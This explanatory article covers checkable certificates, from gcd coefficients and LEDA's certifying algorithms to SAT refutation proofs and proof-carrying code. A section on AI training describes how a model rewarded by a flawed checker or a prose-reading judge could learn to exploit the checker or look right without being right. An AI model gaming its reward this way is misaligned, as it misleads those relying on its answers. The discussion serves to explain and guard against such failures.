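# Training AI models to give checkable certificates with their answers

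## What is a checkable certificate, and why ask a model for one?

A checkable certificate is extra output that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm the answer without trusting its source. Computer scientists developed the idea as a defence against faulty programs. Researchers now apply it to AI models, whose wrong answers can read as well as their right ones.

Take a small case. A program reports that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of 252 and 198, meaning the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. With only the number 18 in hand, a user must either trust the program or redo the work. Suppose the program also prints three equations:

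- 252 = 14 · 18
- 198 = 11 · 18
- 18 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198

The first two equations show that 18 divides both numbers. The last one shows that no larger number does. Let d be any number that divides both 252 and 198. Then d also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, so it divides their difference, 18, and cannot be larger than 18. Anyone who can multiply and subtract can confirm the answer this way, even if the equations came from a buggy program or a dishonest person.

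The same argument works for every pair of numbers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of the subject, proves this as its first lemma: if g divides a and b, and g = sa + tb for some integers s and t, then g is the greatest common divisor of a and b.

The coefficients 4 and −5 come from Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 252 by 198 leaves 54, dividing 198 by 54 leaves 36, dividing 54 by 36 leaves 18, and 18 divides 36 exactly. Working backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 · 54 − 198 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198. The person checking doesn't need to know any of this, and could also accept 18 = 9 · 198 − 7 · 252.

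Some vocabulary, which the example makes concrete. The prover is the untrusted model or program that produces the answer and its certificate. The checker is the fixed, trusted program or person that accepts or rejects the certificate, here anyone doing the arithmetic. The specification is the exact formal statement of what an answer must satisfy: g divides both numbers, and no larger number does. (Usage varies. The literature on certifying algorithms often has "witness" for certificate. Work on interactive proofs, where the two sides exchange messages, has "verifier" for checker, as does *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which brings such proofs to AI safety.)

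A checker is sound if no false answer has a certificate that it accepts. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the gcd of 252 and 198 is 9. It can show that 9 divides both, but it can't write 9 as an integer combination of 252 and 198, because every such combination is a multiple of 18. If it claims 36 instead, it fails because 36 does not divide 198. A checker is complete if every true answer has a certificate that it accepts. This holds for greatest common divisors because suitable coefficients always exist, by Bézout's lemma. Completeness means only that a certificate exists, so a prover may know the right answer and still fail to find a certificate for it.

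The user must still trust the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to guarantee the answer. In the example, it contains the arithmetic, the short argument about d, the machine that runs the check, and the two input numbers. The inputs are easy to overlook, but if the checker reads them from the prover's output instead of the user's own copy, a prover can swap 198 for 180 and supply a valid certificate that the answer is 36. The trusted base does not include Euclid's algorithm or the program that ran it. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) write in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that a checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm, "yet it is all the user has to trust".

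In symbols, let x be the input, y the answer and w the certificate. Write φ(x) for "x is a legitimate input", ψ(x, y) for the specification, and W(x, y, w) for the test that the checker carries out. Soundness then comes down to one implication, which someone has to prove once:

φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y).

Checking that an input satisfies the condition φ can take longer than computing the answer. Suppose a program searches a list that should be sorted for a number z and reports that z is absent. Two neighbouring entries, one smaller than z and one larger, certify the claim only if the list is sorted. Confirming that means reading the whole list, which takes far longer than the search did. McConnell and colleagues therefore let such a certificate prove the weaker statement that either the input violates φ or the answer is right.

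An explanation can be true, clear and useful without being a certificate, because a false answer can have an explanation that is just as good. For example, a program could write, "I applied Euclid's algorithm to 252 and 198, and the last non-zero remainder was 18." If it wrote 6 instead of 18, a reader who did not redo the work would find the sentence equally convincing.

Even a complete record of the computation is not enough, because checking each step would show only that the program ran as written. The user would still need a proof that the program computes the right thing. An empty certificate would not help either, because the checker would have to solve the whole problem itself. To exclude both cases, McConnell and colleagues ask that the check be trivial to carry out and that the implication above have a simple proof. They concede that "trivial" and "simple" are partly matters of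 taste.

### From program checking to certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues trace the old practice of checking results to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra describes a partial check for multiplication. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of program checking to deal with ordinary software bugs. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and proving a program correct on all inputs was infeasible for most software. Blum proposed checking each result as the program produces it.

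Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition of a program checker as a randomised procedure that may run the suspect program any number of times, on any inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, where the user chooses k. If the program is wrong on the input being checked, the checker must output "buggy" with at least the same probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on some other, either output is allowed. A procedure that runs a second, correct program and compares the results meets this definition but is useless. Kompella and Adleman therefore add that a useful checker must run much faster than any program that solves the problem.

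The paper's example is modular exponentiation, the operation underneath RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. To check the program's answer, the checker picks a random exponent f and also asks the program for the remainders of aᶠ and aᵇ⁺ᶠ. It then tests whether the program's answers for aᵇ and aᶠ, multiplied together modulo m, equal its answer for aᵇ⁺ᶠ. A program that is wrong at b but right at most other exponents will probably fail this test. The checker must first establish that the program is right at most exponents, and most of the paper is about how to do that with little computation.

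The program in this scheme doesn't have to output anything beyond its answer. This makes the scheme general, but the checker may rerun the program on altered inputs, so the check can take longer than the original work, as Dumas and Kaltofen (2018) point out in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*. They consider a customer who buys computation from a cloud service and wants to verify the result before paying. A check is useful to that customer only if it takes less work than recomputing the answer, so they include this requirement in their definition of a certificate. McConnell and colleagues distinguish the two traditions in a similar way. Blum and Kannan mostly checked existing programs without changing them, whereas a certifying algorithm must output a certificate with every answer.

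Certifying algorithms became a principle of software design because of a bug in LEDA, a library of data structures and algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that tests whether a graph is planar. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is planar if one can draw it on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that their program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The algorithm was well known and correct, but their code contained a mistake that took them some days to find. They concluded that a yes or no is not enough of an answer to such a complicated question, and that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check.

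For a planar graph, the justification is an embedding, which lists the lines around each point in cyclic order. The checker counts the points (n), the lines (m) and the regions that the embedding implies (f). If the graph is connected, the checker accepts when n + f = m + 2 (Euler's formula). For a non-planar graph, the justification is a piece of the graph that contains one of two small forbidden patterns. By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar graph contains such a piece. The user doesn't need to know that theorem, only the much easier fact that neither pattern can be drawn in the plane without lines crossing.

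The first certifying version took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the old program took time proportional to the size itself, and Mehlhorn and Näher needed further work to close the gap. But the checkers were much shorter than the programs they checked. McConnell and colleagues count about 900 lines of code for the planarity program and 130 for its checkers. For maximum matching, the problem of choosing as many lines of a graph as possible so that no two share an endpoint, they count 280 lines of code for the program and 26 for the checker.

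LEDA's developers adopted the approach across the library from about 1995. According to Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, by 2010 no error had been found in any of the graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy commercial and academic use. They admit that a faulty checker could have let a wrong answer through. Between 2011 and 2014, a group that included Mehlhorn tried to formally prove some of the checkers correct and found a fault in one of them. The matching checker, which was 26 lines of code, never tested whether the edges in a proposed matching belonged to the graph. Its programmers had taken that for granted.

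A certificate can also be checked without knowing how the program works. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates this with sorting. The output must be in order and contain exactly the elements of the input. The order is quick to check, but checking the elements is about as hard as sorting unless the program also reports which input position each output element came from. With those positions, a single pass is enough. This certificate refers only to what sorting means, so one checker works for every sorting program that supplies it, including programs whose inner workings nobody understands.

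### Two uses with an AI model

Nobody can read a large neural network's parameters and prove that it computes greatest common divisors correctly, and tests cover only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from this problem in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They argue that people's ability to judge when to trust machine-learning systems has fallen behind the systems' performance. They ask how to train models whose outputs can be checked by a human, or by another model that takes less compute and is better understood.

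Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a program, a person or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely.

Checking a certificate can supply the reward in training, so nobody has to prepare an answer key. For greatest common divisors, a program draws pairs of numbers at random, the model replies with g and two coefficients, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the equations hold and 0 if they do not. Researchers have trained models on nearly this task. McConnell and colleagues noticed the same advantage in software testing, where a certifying program can be tested on any input, not just those whose correct output someone already knows.

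A certificate can also be used after training to check each answer the model gives a user. This is the older use, and the one intended in LEDA. Training changes how often a model is right, but if a trained model answers 95 out of 100 gcd questions correctly and gives no certificates, its user can't tell whether a particular answer is one of the five mistakes. If an answer comes with a certificate that passes the checker, the user knows that answer is correct, regardless of the model's record or how it was built. Checking doesn't make the model more capable, though, so if it seldom finds valid coefficients, the checker will reject most of its answers.

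Training also requires a much more reliable checker, and one that is good enough for testing answers in use may not be good enough as a source of reward. In the code that Abdulaziz and colleagues print, the matching checker with the missing test uses only the length of the proposed matching, which it compares with an upper bound computed from numerical labels on the points. It therefore accepts an output that labels every point 1 and lists as many invented lines as the graph has points. A matching program with an ordinary bug would hardly ever produce such an output, which may be why the flaw went unnoticed for so long. But if a model rewarded whenever the checker accepts its output ever stumbled on this trick, which is far easier than finding a maximum matching, it would get the full reward and training would reinforce the trick.

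The danger grows when the judge is a person or a model reading prose. Suppose a judge who does no arithmetic scores explanations of gcd answers. Correct answers may well score higher on average, but so may answers with a confident tone, tidy layout or familiar-looking steps, and training will strengthen whatever raised the score. Appearance-optimization is training that makes answers look better to their judge without making them better. Anil and colleagues deliberately create an incentive for it by rewarding the prover for getting a "yes" whether or not "yes" is correct. This incentive does no harm when the checker is sound, because the prover can only get a greatest common divisor approved by finding the correct one.

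How far that protection extends depends partly on which tasks have certificates that are easy to check. Computing greatest common divisors, sorting lists and testing whether a graph is planar all do, but nobody knows of a short certificate showing that a summary of a medical file has left out nothing important. It also depends on whether training a model to produce certificates stops it from learning to look right instead of being right. The model might keep learning this wherever the checker doesn't apply, which includes gaps in a loosely written specification, the prose around the certificate, and tasks that have no checker.

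## How can a solver prove that a problem has no solution?

With greatest common divisors, the same three equations show that 18 divides both numbers and that nothing larger does. For many other problems, a solution can be shown directly but its absence can't. For example, someone who claims that no workable timetable exists has no timetable to show as evidence. The standard problem of this kind is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Developers of SAT solvers, the programs that try to solve it, have spent more than twenty years working out what a certificate for "no solution" should look like.

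A SAT formula is a list of clauses over variables that can each be true or false. Each clause joins literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Chip designers use SAT to look for faults by writing a formula that can be satisfied exactly when some input makes the circuit misbehave. They hope the answer is "unsatisfiable", and if that answer is wrong, a faulty chip could go into production.

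A satisfying assignment is a certificate for "satisfiable", since the checker only has to substitute the values and look at each clause once. For the opposite answer, take these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each of the four ways to assign a and b makes one clause false. For instance, setting both to false breaks clause 1, and setting both to true breaks clause 4. Listing the assignments is therefore a proof, but the list doubles in length with every extra variable. For 100 variables, it would have about 10³⁰ entries.

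In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its cube. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. SAT belongs to NP. If it also belonged to coNP, the two classes would be equal, because every problem in NP translates into SAT. Most complexity theorists expect that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Certifying a count faces the same obstacle. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) note in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that nobody knows a short certificate that a formula has exactly K satisfying assignments. Such a certificate would imply NP = coNP, because it would cover unsatisfiable formulas as the case K = 0.

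### A refutation in two lines

The four clauses have a better refutation than the list. If a is false, clause 1 requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so a must be true. We can add this as clause 5, which consists of a alone. Clause 5 requires a to be true, and clause 3 then requires b to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Logicians record such a contradiction as the empty clause, which has no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it.

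The oldest formal version of this reasoning is resolution. The rule derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x", where C and D stand for the remaining literals. It is sound because C must hold if x is false, and D must hold if x is true. Clauses 1 and 2 give "a", clauses 3 and 4 give "not a", and those two results give the empty clause. Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, though it may be extremely long.

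Writing out every resolution step produces large files. With reverse unit propagation (RUP), the prover writes only the clauses it derives. To check a proposed clause, the checker first sets all its literals to false. It then looks for a clause in which every literal but one is false, sets the remaining unassigned literal to true, and repeats. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the proposed clause follows from the others. The argument for clause 5 above used this kind of check.

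A modern solver that uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) guesses some values and propagates their consequences until a clause fails. It then derives a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused the failure. These learned clauses pass the RUP check, so the solver can print them as it runs and has a proof when it finishes.

DRAT, the format that became standard in the 2010s, is a list of such clauses. With a written as 1, b as 2 and a zero to end each line, the whole proof for the example is:

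```
1 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause a, and the second adds the empty clause. The D in DRAT stands for deletion. Solvers delete old clauses to save memory, and the file marks when the checker can do the same.

The remaining letters, RAT, stand for "resolution asymmetric tautology", a rule that permits adding some clauses that do not follow from the formula. A clause C qualifies if it contains a literal x such that resolving C with each clause containing "not x" gives a clause that passes the RUP check. Adding C may rule out some satisfying assignments, but never all of them. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but makes every literal in C false. Changing x to true makes C true, and only clauses containing "not x" could become false. Resolving C with any of these gives a clause that was true before the change. The literals from C were all false then, so the other clause must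 contain a true literal besides "not x", and that literal stays true. This rule also lets a prover introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, for example "let z mean a and b", which matters for the length of proofs, discussed later.

LRAT, which Luís Cruz-Filipe, Marijn Heule and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds hints. The example becomes:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line gives the number and content of clause 5, then lists clauses 1 and 2 as hints, to be used in that order. The second derives the empty clause from clauses 5, 3 and 4. A DRAT checker gets no hints, so it has to search for the useful clauses among what may be millions. This search takes most of its time and requires the same intricate data structures that make solvers fast but hard to get right. An LRAT checker looks up the few clauses listed and confirms that they justify the new clause, so it can be both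 faster and much simpler.

### Who checks the checker?

Anyone can detect a wrong "satisfiable" answer by testing the assignment, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer could go unnoticed for years unless another solver happened to find a solution to the same formula. In 2010, Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere ran solvers, including competition entrants, on randomly generated formulas and found crashes and wrong answers. The SAT Competition, where solvers compete on a common set of formulas, first ran separate tracks for certified answers and later made proofs compulsory in its main track. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" without an acceptable proof gets no credit for that answer.

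The usual DRAT checker, DRAT-trim, is a substantial C program that could have bugs of its own. To guard against them, DRAT-trim can work backwards through the solver's proof from the empty clause, find the steps that matter, and write them out in the LRAT format with hints. A small LRAT checker then confirms the result. It rejects the file if DRAT-trim made a mistake, so the user no longer has to trust either the solver or DRAT-trim.

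An LRAT checker is simple enough to prove correct, and researchers have done so in several proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical arguments mechanically (a later section covers one of them, Lean). They proved that if the checker accepts a proof for a formula, the formula has no satisfying assignment, an implication of the same form as the one in the first section. For one such checker, cake_lpr, the theorem also covers the machine code that runs. This is stronger assurance than LEDA's developers had for their 26-line matching checker, which turned out to lack a test.

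The user must still trust the proof assistant, the hardware and the translation of the original question into a formula. If the translation is wrong, a valid refutation of the formula doesn't show that the original problem has no solution. Formulas for hard problems often include extra clauses that remove symmetrical cases to save time, and a mistake in these clauses can also make the formula wrong.

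### 978 bytes for yes, 200 terabytes for no

Two mathematical problems show how large these certificates can get. The first is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. Each number becomes a variable, and each triple becomes two clauses, one forbidding all red and the other all blue. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a colouring exists for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825.

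The certificate for 7,824 is the colouring itself, which fits in 978 bytes at one bit per number. The DRAT proof for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. The solver had split the problem into about a million cases and worked for roughly two days on 800 processor cores. The three researchers also published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could regenerate the full proof, though this meant repeating much of the computation. Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later used the proof assistant Coq to verify both the formula and the refutation, including the clauses that removed symmetrical cases.

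Heule's 2017 solution of Schur number five needed ten times the space. Schur number five is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that a + b = c never holds among numbers of the same colour. The answer is 160. A list of 160 colours proves that 160 is possible, while the proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes. Finding that proof took about 14 CPU years, equivalent to one processor running for 14 years. Heule certified the proof with a formally verified checker. For both problems, checking the proof also took years of CPU time.

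So the certificate here is more useful for trusting the answer than for saving time. DRAT proofs at this scale don't meet the first section's requirement that a certificate be much easier to check than the answer was to find. Newer tools come closer to meeting it. In 2023 Florian Pollitt, Mathias Fleury and Biere made the solver CaDiCaL write LRAT directly, without going through DRAT-trim, and checking then took less time than solving. Lean has a built-in procedure that calls CaDiCaL and checks the LRAT proof before it accepts the result.

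By 2025 certificates had also spread beyond SAT, largely through pseudo-Boolean proof logging. The proof format for the checker VeriPB replaces clauses with inequalities over 0-1 variables. For example, the clause "a or not b" becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. Solvers for scheduling, graph problems and optimization can log their reasoning this way, and a formally verified checker, CakePB, can confirm it. For an optimization problem, the certificate consists of a solution and a proof that no better one exists. The SAT Competition has accepted pseudo-Boolean proofs since 2023.

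### When every resolution proof is too long

Perhaps a cleverer solver could have found a short refutation for 7,825, but mathematicians have shown that some formulas have no short resolution proof.

The pigeonhole principle gives the best-known example of a formula with no short resolution refutation. The formula encodes the false statement that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, using a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. One set of clauses puts each pigeon in at least one hole, and another forbids any two pigeons from sharing a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of this formula has a length exponential in n. The learned clauses of a basic CDCL solver amount to a resolution refutation, so the solver also needs exponential time, whichever variables and values it guesses.

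A person sees the contradiction at once by counting, and resolution has no means of counting. Inequalities do. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for "pigeon 1, 2 or 3 is in this hole". The clauses say that no two of them can be 1 together:

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3/2, and since the left side must be a whole number, the bound rounds down to 1. The same method works for any number of pigeons. Summing over all n holes shows that at most n pigeons have places, while summing over the pigeons shows that at least n + 1 do. The proof has polynomial length, and VeriPB's format can express it.

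Resolution becomes much stronger when the prover may define new variables. In 1976 Stephen Cook used this to give a polynomial-length refutation of the pigeonhole formula, which puts n + 1 pigeons in n holes. His new variables describe the arrangement after the last pigeon and the last hole are removed. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole. The RAT rule allows such definitions, so DRAT also has short proofs for this formula. A solver still has to find them, and most do not look for such definitions.

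Resolution is complete, but a checker can't use a certificate that is too large to store. Whether a correct "no" has a usable certificate depends on the proof system.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The time needed for search is a separate question from proof length. For 25 years, many results about search rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three literals, needs time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables.

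In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

up to polynomial factors, for some constant C. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), points out that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related claim about longer clauses, falls too. Both companies formalized their results in Lean. People have since found simpler arguments, among them an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that John D. Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

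The new method counts satisfying assignments instead of searching for one. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of it using two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Because the clauses share x₂, one can't count solutions to each separately and multiply. The example therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T) · x₂ + T · x₃, where T is an adjustable number. Each clause gets a score of 1 if true and 0 if false, extended by a polynomial to values in between. Multiplying the scores and adding up over all assignments gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the problem splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the total is 3 · 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so going back to T = 0 gives 5, the true count. The full algorithm does the same with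 higher-degree polynomials and formulas that never split so neatly.

When a deterministic algorithm answers "no", the record of its run is a certificate that no solution exists, provided that the algorithm is correct. Randomised algorithms for 3-SAT had reached about 1.307ⁿ steps before 2026, but they can miss a solution that exists, so a failed search does not prove that there is none. Recording the coin flips would not help, because a dishonest prover could choose flips that miss the solution.

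The new algorithms are deterministic. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states this about its own algorithm, and Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* states it about OpenAI's. The record of a run can therefore serve as a certificate, so every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has one whose length grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c > 0. Liu's best deterministic method, from *Chain, Generalization of Covering Code, and Deterministic Algorithm for k-SAT* (2018), takes about 1.328ⁿ steps, so records of its runs could only be guaranteed to give certificates of about that length. The Lean proofs are the reason to believe that the new algorithms are correct.

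Such a record is still a poor certificate, because checking it takes about as long as the original run, and the checker could just as well run the algorithm again. The speed-up also doesn't reach any formula that anyone could write down. Szeider worked through the parameters in OpenAI's paper and found that the version behind its main theorem is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof and found that the algorithm's guaranteed running time beats 2ⁿ only above an even larger threshold. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that the "grid" algorithms it studies give no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says of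 using the method for real SAT problems, "It will never beat CDCL". That seems right for every formula that will fit in a computer.

### Lower bounds that never needed the hypothesis

Many theorems of the form "if ETH holds, this problem takes at least so long" have lost their premise, though their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing these theorems on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In its 3-SAT form, it rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not come close to that, since √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. Under this assumption, many of the old bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for 3-SAT on planar formulas, ETH ruled out any time of the form 2^(o(√n)), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis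 still rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

Haken's theorem needs no such repair, because it is about the length of resolution proofs and assumes nothing about how hard search is. The same is true of a 1988 result by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi, who showed that almost all random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses per variable need resolution refutations of length at least 2^(cn), for some c > 0. On large enough formulas of this kind, the record of the new algorithms' computation is shorter than any resolution refutation. Translating such records into resolution proofs therefore requires an exponential increase in length. A basic CDCL solver must also eventually become slower than the new method, though only on formulas too large to matter in practice. The new method's advantage comes from arithmetic with polynomials, which resolution cannot simulate efficiently.

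Little is known about stronger systems. Nobody has proved that any family of unsatisfiable formulas lacks polynomial-length proofs in resolution with new definitions, so nobody has proved it for DRAT either. The question is also open for some much weaker systems. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web guide to open problems, lists it as open in December 2026 for a system that restricts proofs to formulas of bounded depth but allows counting modulo a prime.

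These questions are tied to whether NP equals coNP. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that the two classes are equal exactly when some proof system with a polynomial-time checker has a polynomial-length proof for every unsatisfiable formula. Haken's theorem rules out resolution, but proving that NP and coNP differ would require ruling out every such system. The refutation of ETH does not determine whether the classes are equal, because its certificates, though shorter than 2^(cn), still grow faster than every polynomial. A checker can avoid this limit by asking the prover random questions instead of reading a fixed file. Goenka and Jhanwar work with a classical protocol in which such a checker confirms even an exact count of solutions in polynomial time, with a small chance of error.

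## How can a program carry a proof that it is safe or correct?

A certifying sorting program attaches a new certificate to every list it sorts. Users sometimes prefer a single certificate for the program itself, which covers every input and needs checking only once, before the first run. Proof-carrying code provides such a certificate for one kind of claim, that a program is safe to run.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced the idea for operating systems. The kernel here is the core of an operating system, not the kernel of a proof assistant. Some programs run much faster inside it, but one bad memory access there can crash the whole machine. The paper's main example is the packet filter, a short routine that an application installs to pick out the network packets it wants. The filter must be fast because it runs on every incoming packet,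 and its author might be careless or hostile.

The operating system acts as host, and whoever supplies the filter is the producer. They proceed in four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This states which memory a program may read or write, what the host guarantees when it starts the program (the precondition), and which rules of logic and arithmetic a proof may use.
2. A generator, also part of the policy, turns the program into proof obligations. These are logical statements which, if true, ensure that no run of the program breaks the policy.
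3. The producer proves the obligations and attaches the proof to the machine code.
4. The host runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly those obligations. If it does, the host runs the code without further safety checks.

The host repeats step 2 because a dishonest producer could attach a valid proof about some other program. If someone tampers with the code in transit, its obligations will usually change and the old proof will no longer prove them. If the proof still holds for the altered code, that code is safe too. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it shows only where the code came from, and a producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

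### Keeping one memory access within bounds

When a filter starts, register r1 holds the address of the packet and r2 holds its length in bytes. The precondition guarantees that r2 ≥ 64, the minimum for an Ethernet packet. It also allows the filter to read the eight-byte word at address r1 + i whenever i is a multiple of 8 and 0 ≤ i < r2.

Suppose the filter reads the word at offset 8. The generator works backwards from the last instruction, and each read it meets adds a condition. Here it produces the obligation:

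For all values of r1 and r2 that satisfy the precondition, the word at r1 + 8 is readable.

The proof shows that 8 is a multiple of 8, that 0 ≤ 8, and that 8 < 64 ≤ r2. The host confirms these steps once, so the filter never has to compare 8 with the packet's length while it runs.

A read at offset 64, however, requires 64 < r2, which fails for a packet of exactly 64 bytes, so no proof exists. The producer can repair the filter by making it test the length first and skip the read when r2 ≤ 64. The generator turns the test into an "if", so the producer must now prove that the word at r1 + 64 is readable if r2 > 64, which has a short proof.

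If the packet is 65 bytes long, however, the word at offset 64 runs seven bytes past its end. The proof is still valid, because the policy allows reads of any aligned word that starts inside the packet. The host's designers must make sure that those seven bytes are harmless to read. The policy is part of the trusted base, and a proof can only show that a program obeys it.

### What the packet filters cost

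Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175-MHz DEC Alpha workstation.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File with code and proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

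The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Unlike the giant SAT proofs of the previous section, they took far less time to check than to find. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, thousands of times as long as checking it.

The proof-carrying filters also ran faster than the alternatives. They were about ten times faster than the usual method, the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and tests its memory accesses as it runs. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by Software Fault Isolation, which inserts such tests into the machine code. Filters in the safe language Modula-3 were slower too, partly because its type system could not express the fact that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler could not use it. For the TCP filter, the faster running made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200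 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with Software Fault Isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

None of the four filters contains a loop. A loop can run any number of times, so the generator can't work backwards through every pass and instead needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time execution reaches the start of the loop. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that contains a loop and ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. They had to write its invariant by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula's follow-up from January 1997, certifies an assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is only that one register holds a list and another holds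 an integer. That is enough to show that the routine never uses a number as an address, but not that it computes the right sum.

### A smaller trusted base

The proof checker for the filters took about five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the generator. Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that a bug in the generator makes the host check a proof of the wrong formula. By then, a commercial system for Java had a generator of 23,000 lines of C. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, put the whole trusted base of such a system at about 26,000 lines. This included 700 lines of rules about types that the host assumed to be true, and other researchers had already found one of the system's typing rules unsound. A false rule may let a producer "prove" that an unsafe program is safe.

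Foundational proof-carrying code removes both the generator and the assumed typing rules. The host defines, in general-purpose logic, how each machine instruction changes the registers and memory. A forbidden step has no result under this definition, so a program that reads an unreadable address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer must prove that the program is safe directly from the definitions, and also prove any typing rule the argument uses.

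This cut the trusted base to 2,668 lines, more than half of which described the Sparc processor. But the first proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the program, compared with about four times in one of Necula's systems. Wu and colleagues made the proofs smaller by having the producer send a small type-checking program along with a proof that its rules are sound. The host checks that proof once and can then use the type-checker on many programs. This added only 366 lines to the trusted base. According to Princeton University's account of the project, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, all the components existed by 2005, including a compiler that turned ML programs into Sparc machine code with a checkable proof of memory safety.

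### Stack maps in Java

A much lighter form of the idea reached ordinary computers through Java. Java programs are distributed as bytecode, instructions for a simplified machine that each computer simulates. Before running untrusted bytecode, the computer must check that every instruction will receive values of the right type, so that the program can't, for example, use an integer as a memory address.

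The original method infers all the types from the code, and loops make this slow. In an example from *Verified lightweight bytecode verification* (Klein and Nipkow, 2001), a variable holds an integer on the first pass through a loop and a reference to an object on later passes. The types at the start of the loop depend on the types at its end, so the method has to analyze the loop again before it can mark the variable as unusable at the start.

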